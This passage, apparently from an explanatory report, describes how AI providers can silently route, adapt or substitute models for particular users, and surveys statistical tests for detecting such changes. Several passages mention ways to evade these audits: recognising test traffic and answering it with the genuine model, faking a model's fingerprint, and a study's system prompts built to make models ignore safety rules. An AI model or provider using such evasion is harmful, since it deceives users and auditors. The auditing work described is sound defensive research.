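| Compressed weights | How precisely the server stores the weights | Perhaps faster replies or more mistakes | The hash and number format of the weights on that server |
| Filters | Whether the service blocks or changes something | A refusal, an error or an answer that stops halfway | The filter's version, its decision and what it did |
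| Experiments | Any of the above, for a test group | Usually nothing, unless the provider announces it | The name of the experiment and the account's group |

The provider holds all the records in the last column. Users can still save the full reply, the time, the model name and any ID number included with it, so that someone can later find the matching record.

### The same weights with different instructions or settings

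A provider can change a model's behaviour noticeably without changing its weights. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating the system prompt, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Behaviour can also depend on the account. ChatGPT applies age-appropriate behaviour rules by default to a teenager's account once a parent links it to their own, according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

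Stored memory is a common innocent reason why two people get different answers to the same question. If one of them mentioned a nut allergy last month, the service may add that note to their request for a recipe, so the model receives different text for each user. Turning memory off and starting a new conversation usually removes this difference, although it excludes only the notes that the provider's setting controls.

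Compressed weights are harder to notice. Providers can save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a paper about running many customised models on one machine, describes the loss of quality from methods like this as minor. If a provider used compressed weights on only some of its servers, users' answers would depend on which server they reached.

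Providers also adjust how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened this thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It accidentally shortened a third setting, Extended, and did not restore it until 4 February. For 25 days, users who chose Extended got less thinking time under the same model name and setting. OpenAI says it bases such adjustments on ongoing experiments.

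Users can easily blame experiments for differences in a model's behavior, because they can rarely confirm or rule them out. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant suspected the company of testing different programming models on different users but offered no evidence. Only a record of which group an account was in would settle such a suspicion.

### How an adapter changes a shared model

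Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the provider has to store a full copy of the model for each version. An adapter avoids the need for these copies. *LoRA*, short for Low-Rank Adaptation (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), introduced the most widely used kind of adapter.

A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. Take a matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which contains 67,108,864 numbers. The adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two much narrower matrices:

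W′ = W + BA

B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which the person training it can choose. Together the two matrices contain

8,192 × 16 + 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers,

or 0.39% as many as W. But their product, BA, is the same size as W, so the adapter can alter all 67 million numbers at once, though only in a restricted range of patterns.

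Because these files are small, storing many versions of a model takes little extra space. For GPT-3, which took up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues made adapters of about 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred complete copies.

A provider can publish a hash of the base weights W, and prove that every server runs exactly those weights, but still use an adapter to give one user different answers. An investigator who receives the hash should ask whether it also covers any adapters.

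#### Choosing an adapter for each request

The provider can calculate W′ in advance and run it like any other model. This adds no delay, so the speed of the replies wouldn't give the adapter away. But it ties up a copy of the model for each version. To serve many versions from one copy, the server can keep W and BA separate. If x is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix from one user's request, then

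W′x = Wx + BAx.

Sheng and colleagues built a system that uses this as follows:

1. The server keeps one copy of W in the memory of its graphics processor and all the adapters in its ordinary memory.
2. Several requests arrive, each labelled with the adapter it needs.
3. The server copies those adapters to the graphics processor. It also looks at the waiting requests and loads the adapters they will need next.
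4. It computes Wx for all the requests together, which is by far the larger part of the work.
5. It computes BAx separately for each request, with that request's own adapter, and adds the result.

One graphics processor running a small Llama model handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a drop of about 5%. A simpler system that kept a complete copy of the model for each version ran out of memory at 100 versions. This test used artificial traffic, but Sheng and colleagues got similar results with request patterns from a real chatbot website.

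Commonly available software can now apply different adapters for different users. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes serving users with different adapters in the same batch, and NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* documentation explains how to load adapters while the system is running and send requests to the machines that hold them. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the name in a request's model field determines which adapter is used.

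A customer's request normally passes through the provider's own software before it reaches a program like vLLM. The provider's software could substitute a different adapter's name for one account without the customer seeing the change. vLLM can already apply an adapter that the user didn't ask for, because some models require a particular adapter whenever a request includes audio.

An investigator needs a record of the adapter's hash as well as its name. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, an operator can replace an adapter's weights while keeping the same name, as people do in some kinds of training where the adapter changes continually. A log could therefore correctly list "my-adapter" for both Monday and Tuesday even though the weights were different. vLLM warns that changing adapters on a running server is a security risk outside an isolated and fully trusted environment, which suggests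 that an intruder could misuse the feature too.

#### Capability is not evidence of use

A provider could therefore secretly make a personal version of a model for very little money. But neither the research on adapters nor the routing cases described below include a confirmed covert fine-tune aimed at an individual. The invisible safeguards that Anthropic announced for Fable 5 came closest, but they depended on the topic of a request, not on who sent it.

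The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because the target of such a fine-tune would see only slightly different answers, and the proof would be in the provider's own records. Switching users between existing models is much better documented, partly because the services left the other model's name where users could find it.

### ChatGPT's safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said that in its tests these models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

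OpenAI did not tell users when it switched them to another model. On 27 September a user on X published data suggesting that ChatGPT was redirecting messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the router worked one message at a time and that any switch from the default model was temporary. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress.

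*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 of these exchanges. In the accompanying data, one field showed that an automatic switcher was on, and another named the model that had answered. The user had chosen GPT-5, and "Distil that last reply for me" went to that model, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot) went to the safety model.

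A single pair of messages can't show which words mattered, and Lex was arguing a case against OpenAI. But the model names are good evidence that the router redirected messages that showed no sign of distress. The Decoder reported that other users had found similar results.

Many subscribers were angry, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't turn the routing off and that it wasn't clear when switches happened. Turley replied that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. This is a poor check for an investigator because the answer comes from the service under suspicion. The router also considers each message separately, so a neutral question about the model's name may go to a different model from the emotional message before it.

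OpenAI changed the rules again on 3 October, writing that an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did and that the router would use it instead in some modes. About four months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on its cheapest plan but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The free and cheapest plans also lost the distress routing, which OpenAI justified by saying that the newer default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. Two people on different plans could therefore send the same message on the same day and get different models.

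Reaching a usage limit can have the same effect. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that they could not select themselves.

### Codex and checks on whole accounts

ChatGPT's router judged messages. A few months later, OpenAI introduced routing that could depend on the account, which is closer to a tailored model.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming assistant, Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was reserving high-risk cybersecurity uses for vetted professionals and was not immediately offering full access for automated use. Automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable of cyberattacks.

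OpenAI argued that the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Both start by searching a program for security flaws, whether to repair it or to break into it. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company wanted to slow misuse while still supporting legitimate research, and it expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

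On 12 February a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 recorded as the model for a completed reply. They posted the line in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, and asked whether others had also been silently moved. A commenter reported more rerouting later, despite having verified their identity.

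The log line was much better evidence than the change in speed, which heavy traffic that afternoon would have explained equally well. On launch day, another user complained on OpenAI's forum that the genuine GPT-5.3-Codex was perhaps three times slower than its predecessor.

But OpenAI's own service supplied the model name in the log, and the name exposed the switch because OpenAI hadn't hidden it. A deceptive provider could send "gpt-5.3-codex" in that field whatever model had answered, so a correct name would not have proved that the subscriber was getting the right model.

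#### False flags and later notices

OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate security work and even unrelated work. Users reported dozens of false alarms on Codex's public issue tracker, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter claimed that a bug had caused some of the flags and that OpenAI had since fixed it.

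Mistakes about an account matter more than mistakes about a single message. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, including harmless ones, until the user got trusted access or the restriction ended. A programmer whose work kept triggering the monitor would then get a weaker model even for changing the colour of a button. OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases.

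OpenAI also added a notice to an early test version of Codex's command-line program that told users when a request had been rerouted, and promised the same in all its Codex programs within days. By April, Vaughan had described two visible signs of rerouting: a notice in the program and the model name in the response logs.

The case fits the definition of a tailored model because OpenAI changed the routing for selected accounts. It selected them with an automated monitor, for a published safety reason, and offered a way to get the original model back. An investigator with only the answers would have seen one account getting weaker results than another and could not have told this policy from a secret one.

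Both models are no longer available in Codex through a ChatGPT subscription, according to the title of the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. For newer models, OpenAI has a separate policy covering its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to send requests. As of November 2026, this policy, *Cybersecurity checks*, allows OpenAI to temporarily withdraw access if suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. Requests then return an error with the code cyber_policy. OpenAI says Codex has different safeguards.

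An error is much easier to recognise than a substitute model. The API policy can also target individual users. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can attach a separate identifier to each of its users. OpenAI can then cut off one of them, after warnings and a human review, while the company's other customers keep their access. If the company doesn't use identifiers, the whole company may lose access.

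### Different versions for approved users

Some differences between accounts are part of the product. For example, Anthropic offers approved customers Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1. In November 2026, OpenAI had two levels of approval for cybersecurity work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue covered only a particular person or organisation, model and product. Red required a separate application and gave access to specialist models.

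OpenAI also lets developers request a model by an alias, a general name that the service translates into a specific model. The translation can change over time and depends on what OpenAI has approved the customer for. OpenAI can therefore openly give different models to two companies that request the same alias at the same time.

An investigator comparing two accounts should record each one's plan, approvals, project and exact model name before sending the first question. A fixed version name is better than an alias if the service offers both, because it gives the service less choice about which model to run.

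### Faults that affect some users more than others

A provider can also treat users differently without meaning to. In August and early September 2025, some people complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, while others saw nothing unusual. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

The first bug began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how the system spread its work made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

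Some users were affected more than others because the routing was "sticky". Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one. One programmer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same subscription got good ones.

The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. Under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Earlier, a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the same calculation had sometimes made the most probable token disappear. Because of such bugs, an investigator who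 sees a strange choice of words can't assume that somebody has changed the weights.

The misrouting rate also depended on which service customers used to reach Claude. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, while on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. A comparison between an Anthropic account and an Amazon account could have found a real difference unrelated to either user's identity.

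Anthropic deployed a fix about a month after the first bug began. Its usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they couldn't easily examine the bad answers. The company wrote that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify that statement, although the details of the bugs fit the scattered complaints well.

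A user stuck on one of the wrong servers could have seen consistently worse answers on one account and normal answers on another, which would have looked much like targeting. Anthropic's routing records could have identified the cause. Without them, the user could have looked for unconnected users with the same problem that week, and there would have been many on 31 August.

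## Testing whether a hosted model has been changed or replaced

Without the provider's routing records, someone who suspects that a model has changed can only send it questions and study the answers. Before choosing a test, they have to decide what to compare those answers with.

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta does for Llama. The tester can then run a copy of the claimed model, called a reference model, on a computer they control, question it as often as they like, and calculate how likely it was to give any particular answer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so the tester has to compare the service's answers with those it gave earlier or those it gives to another account.

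Comparing new answers with earlier ones reveals a change only if the tester collected the earlier ones before it happened. If a provider has given an account a tailored model since the account opened, both sets of answers come from that model and will match. Comparing the account's answers with another account's avoids this problem but requires other precautions.

### Why an unchanged model gives varying answers

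A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the server picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the server picks it with probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and close to zero the server picks the more likely token almost every time. Each token also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one different token near the start can lead to a different answer.

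Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Servers process several people's requests together, and the other requests can slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probabilities of its possible replies kept fluctuating around their averages. (A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next token.)

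An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, so two different answers are no evidence of a change. The tester has to collect a batch of answers from each side of the comparison and test whether the batches differ more than two batches from one model would. The test has a false alarm rate, which the tester usually sets at 5%, and a detection rate, which depends on the kind of change and the number of answers.

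### Comparing a service with published weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that later researchers have used as a benchmark. It is a two-sample test, meaning that it compares two batches of answers:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each paragraph.
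2. Send the prompts to the service at a temperature of 1, about ten times each, and do the same with the reference model.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match.
4. Find the average number of matches between two reference answers (A), between two of the service's answers (B), and between one of each (C). Calculate A + B − 2C.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and repeat the calculation, several hundred times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the service differs from the reference model.

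A, B and C should be about equal, and the result close to zero, if both batches come from the same model. If A is 12, B is 14 and C is 10, the result is 6, and the shuffling shows how often chance alone would produce a result that large.

With 250 answers from each side, the median detection rate was 77.4% for models with compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The test was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, they detected every swap except some between Llama models, where the detection rate fell to about 75%.

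They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming code and tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. Even after one pass through the training data, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on one subject can therefore alter answers about others, which is encouraging for a tester who doesn't know what a tailored model might have been trained to do.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each of them one company's service for one of four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together AI's passed them all. Each audit cost less than $1. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, and say they showed no provider the results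 before publication.

A failed test doesn't show what changed. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference model's, and three continuations of one Wikipedia fragment all gave the same publisher and year for a book. Changed weights could cause this, but so could a lower temperature, if the service ignored the one the tester requested.

The same test works for closed models if the tester trusts the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it to compare answers from three shadow APIs, which resell access to other companies' models, with those from the official services. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

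#### Asking each question once

The two-sample test repeats every prompt about ten times, which ordinary users rarely do. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer to each prompt from the service, because the reference model does the repetition:

1. Choose 100 prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots.
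2. Send each prompt to the service once and to the reference model 100 times.
3. Score every answer with the reference model. For each token in the answer, find its place in the reference model's list of likely next tokens and take the logarithm. The score is the average, so an answer that always uses the likeliest token gets 0.
4. Find where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores for that prompt. If it is higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30.
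5. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An unchanged model should produce low, middling and high ranks equally often. If the service runs another model, many of its words will be unusual for the reference model, so the ranks will probably bunch towards 1. To measure the bunching, the tester sorts the n ranks from r_1 to r_n and calculates

1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)².

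The fractions in the sum are the values that perfectly even ranks would have, so bunched ranks make the total larger.

Zhu and colleagues varied the proportion of substituted answers from none to all and averaged the test's detection rates. With weights compressed to 4 bits, the averages were 0.39 for a Gemma model, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. With 8 bits, they were 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral and 0.13 for Llama. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and no ability to detect substitution would also average 0.05, so this one almost entirely missed 8-bit compression in Gemma and Mistral.

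Hidden instructions were much easier to detect. When Zhu and colleagues added system prompts designed to make the models ignore their safety rules, the averages rose to between 0.86 and 0.90. They could also detect when a model had been fine-tuned with an adapter for one pass through 500 examples, or completely replaced by another model.

The rank-based test was also less sensitive to trivial differences in format. A service run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer. This shifted every character by one position, and the two-sample test detected a difference in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the two-sample test detected a difference in only 21% of trials. The rank-based test had detected a difference in 19% of trials without the correction.

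### Watching a service for changes

A tester without access to a model's weights can still record how the service behaves now and check later whether it has changed. The two cheapest methods need only one token from each reply.

#### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These contain far more information than the chosen token. If the probability of "yes" falls from 80% to 75%, the answer will usually still be "yes", but a tester can see the drop in the log probabilities.

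Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the model the letter "x" about ten times, ask for one token of output each time, and save the log probabilities. Later they repeat this. For each token on the lists, they average its log probability within each batch and take the difference between the two averages. The test result is the mean absolute difference across tokens. To see how large it would be by chance, they shuffle the requests between the batches and recompute it.

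To measure sensitivity, they made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the chance that a test of an altered model gives a larger result than a test of an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and the two-sample test scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with the two-sample test.

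Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but small changes made with an adapter were hard for every method to detect. In one model, a step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. After 256 steps, adapter training had changed them about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues did detect adapters, but theirs were trained much more intensively, with a learning rate 100 times higher and a rank of 64 instead of 8. So a heavily trained adapter can be easy to detect even though none of the tests here detect a lightly trained one. Light training might be enough for a provider that wants to make a subtle change for one user.

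Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so outsiders don't know how many of the 37 involved new weights. At least one was probably harmless, because it changed the tokens' names but not their probabilities.

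The main obstacle is limited access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

#### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method looks for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that a prompt that used to produce both tokens produces only one. If one token is clearly more likely, the same change usually has no visible effect.

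1. Send many very short prompts to the service, three times each, at a temperature of zero.
2. Keep five that produced more than one answer.
3. Send each of these 50 times and record how often each answer appears.
4. For every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

Suppose a prompt produces "A" and "B" equally often. Three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time even if nothing has changed, so matching answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening with all of five such prompts is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

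This method scored 0.9 on the same scale on the altered test models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The two-sample test cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, even after the researchers adapted it to a temperature of zero. The new method still scored 0.87 when the only alteration was one step of fine-tuning.

With up to 2,000 prompts and without paying for extra reasoning, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one near-tie on 76% of 131 live endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

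The method fails if the model reasons before answering and the service hides that reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

### Recognising a model by its favourite numbers

Near-ties differ from model to model, so they can't show which model has replaced another. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by their answers to questions such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing numbers at random. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often returned 47 and Llama 3.3 most often returned 53.

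Bruckner put ten questions of this kind, on topics such as numbers, colours, animals and cities, to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. To check a suspect service, the tester puts the same questions to it and to a trusted service, then measures the distance between the two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

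With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test can wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models while wrongly accepting 7.3% of substituted ones. Using eight combinations, or about 120 requests, raises both error rates to 10.6%. If an auditor used the full set on 1,000 endpoints, 50 of which ran the wrong model, the test would flag about 46 of those 50, but also about 69 of the 950 running the right model. A single failure is therefore a reason to test again by another method.

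The comparison also found possible relabelling. The answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those from an open-weight Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and does not accuse the company of fraud.

The impostors in this experiment were entirely different models, so the error rates don't measure how well the test would detect a small fine-tune. Bruckner also excluded models whose hidden reasoning users can't switch off.

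### How an honest provider can fail

Two companies can run the same weights honestly and still give measurably different answers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. Ten of those pairs differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models did. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) found differences in 14 of 15 such pairs and attributed them to compressed weights and different server software.

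Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, list several choices that providers make, usually without documenting them:

- A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, and so can a substitute model.
- Some providers remove unlikely tokens before the server chooses, which makes the answers more uniform.
- Penalties for repetition lower the probability of words that the answer has already used. The developer of one tested model applied such a penalty on its own service.
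- A default system prompt changes the model's tone and vocabulary.
- Different server software can produce different answers from the same weights and settings.

The earlier tests compare a service with one or two setups, so any of these choices can cause a false alarm. If the tester raises the threshold to allow for all of them, the test may miss real substitution. API-TAIL tries to distinguish substitution from these choices by looking for individual answers that stand out from the rest. Changing the temperature affects the whole batch, whereas a provider that replaces some answers adds a few odd ones to a normal batch.

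The test needs the published weights but only text from the service:

1. Send about 200 different prompts, once each.
2. Use the reference model to score how surprising each answer is. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Add up how far each token's surprise is above or below what the model would produce on average at that point, and divide by the standard deviation of that sum.
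3. Recalculate the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keep the temperature at which they average closest to zero. This absorbs most of the shift that affects the whole batch.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3.
5. Compare the count with a threshold from the reference model's own answers under 16 to 19 legitimate setups. The threshold is high enough to keep false alarms at or below 5% in all of them.

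If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.3 answers in 200 would exceed 3 by chance. The actual thresholds were five to eight answers, which shows how many odd answers legitimate settings can produce.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary endpoints for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When they left repetition penalties out of the legitimate setups, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. They also adapted the rank-based and two-sample tests to allow for the same setups, but with 200 requests, neither detected any cases in which 10% of the answers came from another model. Those two tests did much better in the papers that introduced them, where the researchers knew exactly which settings an honest service would use.

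Whether a change is legitimate depends on what the tester wants to know. A default system prompt for all users is an ordinary business choice, but special instructions for one account would make the model a tailored one. API-TAIL allows for one default system prompt, so it might miss a mild change of instructions. But it did flag an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A tester who suspects changed instructions would do better to use the rank-based test, with the same known settings on both sides.

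For the same reason, testers should use the API rather than a chat app if they can. An app's own instructions and stored memories could make almost any comparison with a reference model fail.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can also send only a fraction of a user's requests to another model. This makes detection much harder for any test that relies on averages.

Suppose the tester gives each answer a score. The genuine model's scores average 0 and the substitute's average d, both with a standard deviation of σ. If a fraction r of the answers comes from the substitute, the overall average is only rd. The average of n answers varies by chance by about σ/√n. The shift therefore stands out only if rd is at least some multiple, c, of that amount:

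n ≥ (cσ / rd)².

For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, c is about 2.5. If d equals σ, the tester needs 7 answers (6.2 rounded up) to detect full substitution. At 10% substitution, the shift is a tenth as large, so the tester needs 100 times as many answers, about 620. At 5% substitution, the tester needs about 2,500.

Counting odd answers can be much cheaper. Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask for random numbers or strings and look for "tells", answers that the genuine model would almost never give. If the substitute produces a tell with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one in n answers is

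1 − (1 − rq)^n.

If half of a substitute model's answers contain a tell, meaning a feature that gives the substitute away, a tester needs 5 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a tell when the substitute gives every answer, and 59 when it gives 10% of them. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the substitute's share of answers, because a single tell is evidence however many genuine answers surround it. The test works only if the genuine model almost never produces the same tell.

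Their measurements with commercial models were close to this rule. The last column shows what the rule for averages would predict, starting from the same eight requests:

| Share of answers from the other model | Requests needed | Requests if the number grew as 1/r² |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 16 | 32 |
| 10% | 32 | 128 |
| 5% | 64 | 512 |

These are medians for pairs of models that the test can tell apart. The practical version of the method, IRIS, controls false alarms more strictly, and the number of requests it needs does grow as 1/r². With 80 requests and 30% substitution, it detected 85% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That result leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them closely related, because their answers were too similar.

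IRIS can also estimate the fraction of answers that come from the substitute. Suppose a tell appears in 2% of the genuine model's answers and 52% of the substitute's, and the tester sees one in 12% of the answers received. The substitute's share is then (12 − 2) / (52 − 2), or 20%. In trials with known substitutes, Zhang and colleagues estimated the fraction to within about 4 percentage points.

API-TAIL also counts odd answers, and its results show how much depends on the substitute. Here the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the answers were short:

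| Substitute | Share of answers | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version | 5% | 6% detected | 9% | 17% |
| | 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 5% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
| | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 5% substitution, only about ten of 200 answers come from the other model. The test's threshold was seven odd-looking answers, so most of those ten had to look odd for the test to detect the substitution. DeepSeek's answers usually did, but the older Qwen model's rarely did.

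Sending more requests doesn't always improve detection. When Mei and colleagues took long answers from the older Qwen model on its developer's own platform, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. Those answers apparently contained too few oddities for this test to find.

All these calculations assume that the provider picks requests at random. ChatGPT's safety router picked them by content, and a tailored model might alter answers on only one subject. If it altered one answer in 1,000, the tester in the example above would need about 6,000 random questions for a 95% chance of seeing a tell. If the tester asked about that subject, a larger fraction of the answers would be altered, and far fewer questions might be enough.

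### Why test questions should resemble ordinary use

A good test includes the kinds of questions the user normally asks. If a journalist suspects that a model treats questions about one company differently, asking it to continue Wikipedia paragraphs is unlikely to reveal this. The tester can reuse some of the journalist's old questions, send them from the journalist's account, and spread them over several working days.

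A dishonest provider might also recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model, in which case the audit wouldn't show which model ordinary users get. Hundreds of requests containing just the letter "x" are easy to recognise, as is the same paragraph sent ten times. Partly for this reason, Zhu and colleagues used real conversations and asked each question once. They haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

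Bruckner argues that questions about random colours or cities would be hard to filter out because they can be worded in endless ways, but hasn't yet tested whether rewording affects the results. Someone could also fake the answers by fine-tuning a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin say another research team has shown is possible.

Services can unintentionally make testing harder. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, which broke the one-token version of log probability tracking there. OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for one token.

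### Choosing a test

The tests suit different situations, and a tester with enough access can use a cheap one to watch for changes and a more thorough one to investigate them:

| What the tester has | Suspected change | Suitable test | Budget | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights and known settings | Hidden instructions, fine-tuning or 4-bit compression | Rank-based uniformity test | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers from the reference model | Mostly misses 8-bit compression |
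| Published weights but unknown settings | Another model answers some requests | API-TAIL | 200 to 400 requests; 200 cost less than $0.16, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor | Can miss close relatives and mild changes of instructions |
| Published weights or a trusted service | A different model or strong compression | Two-sample test | About 250 requests, for less than $1 | Honest differences in settings can cause false alarms |
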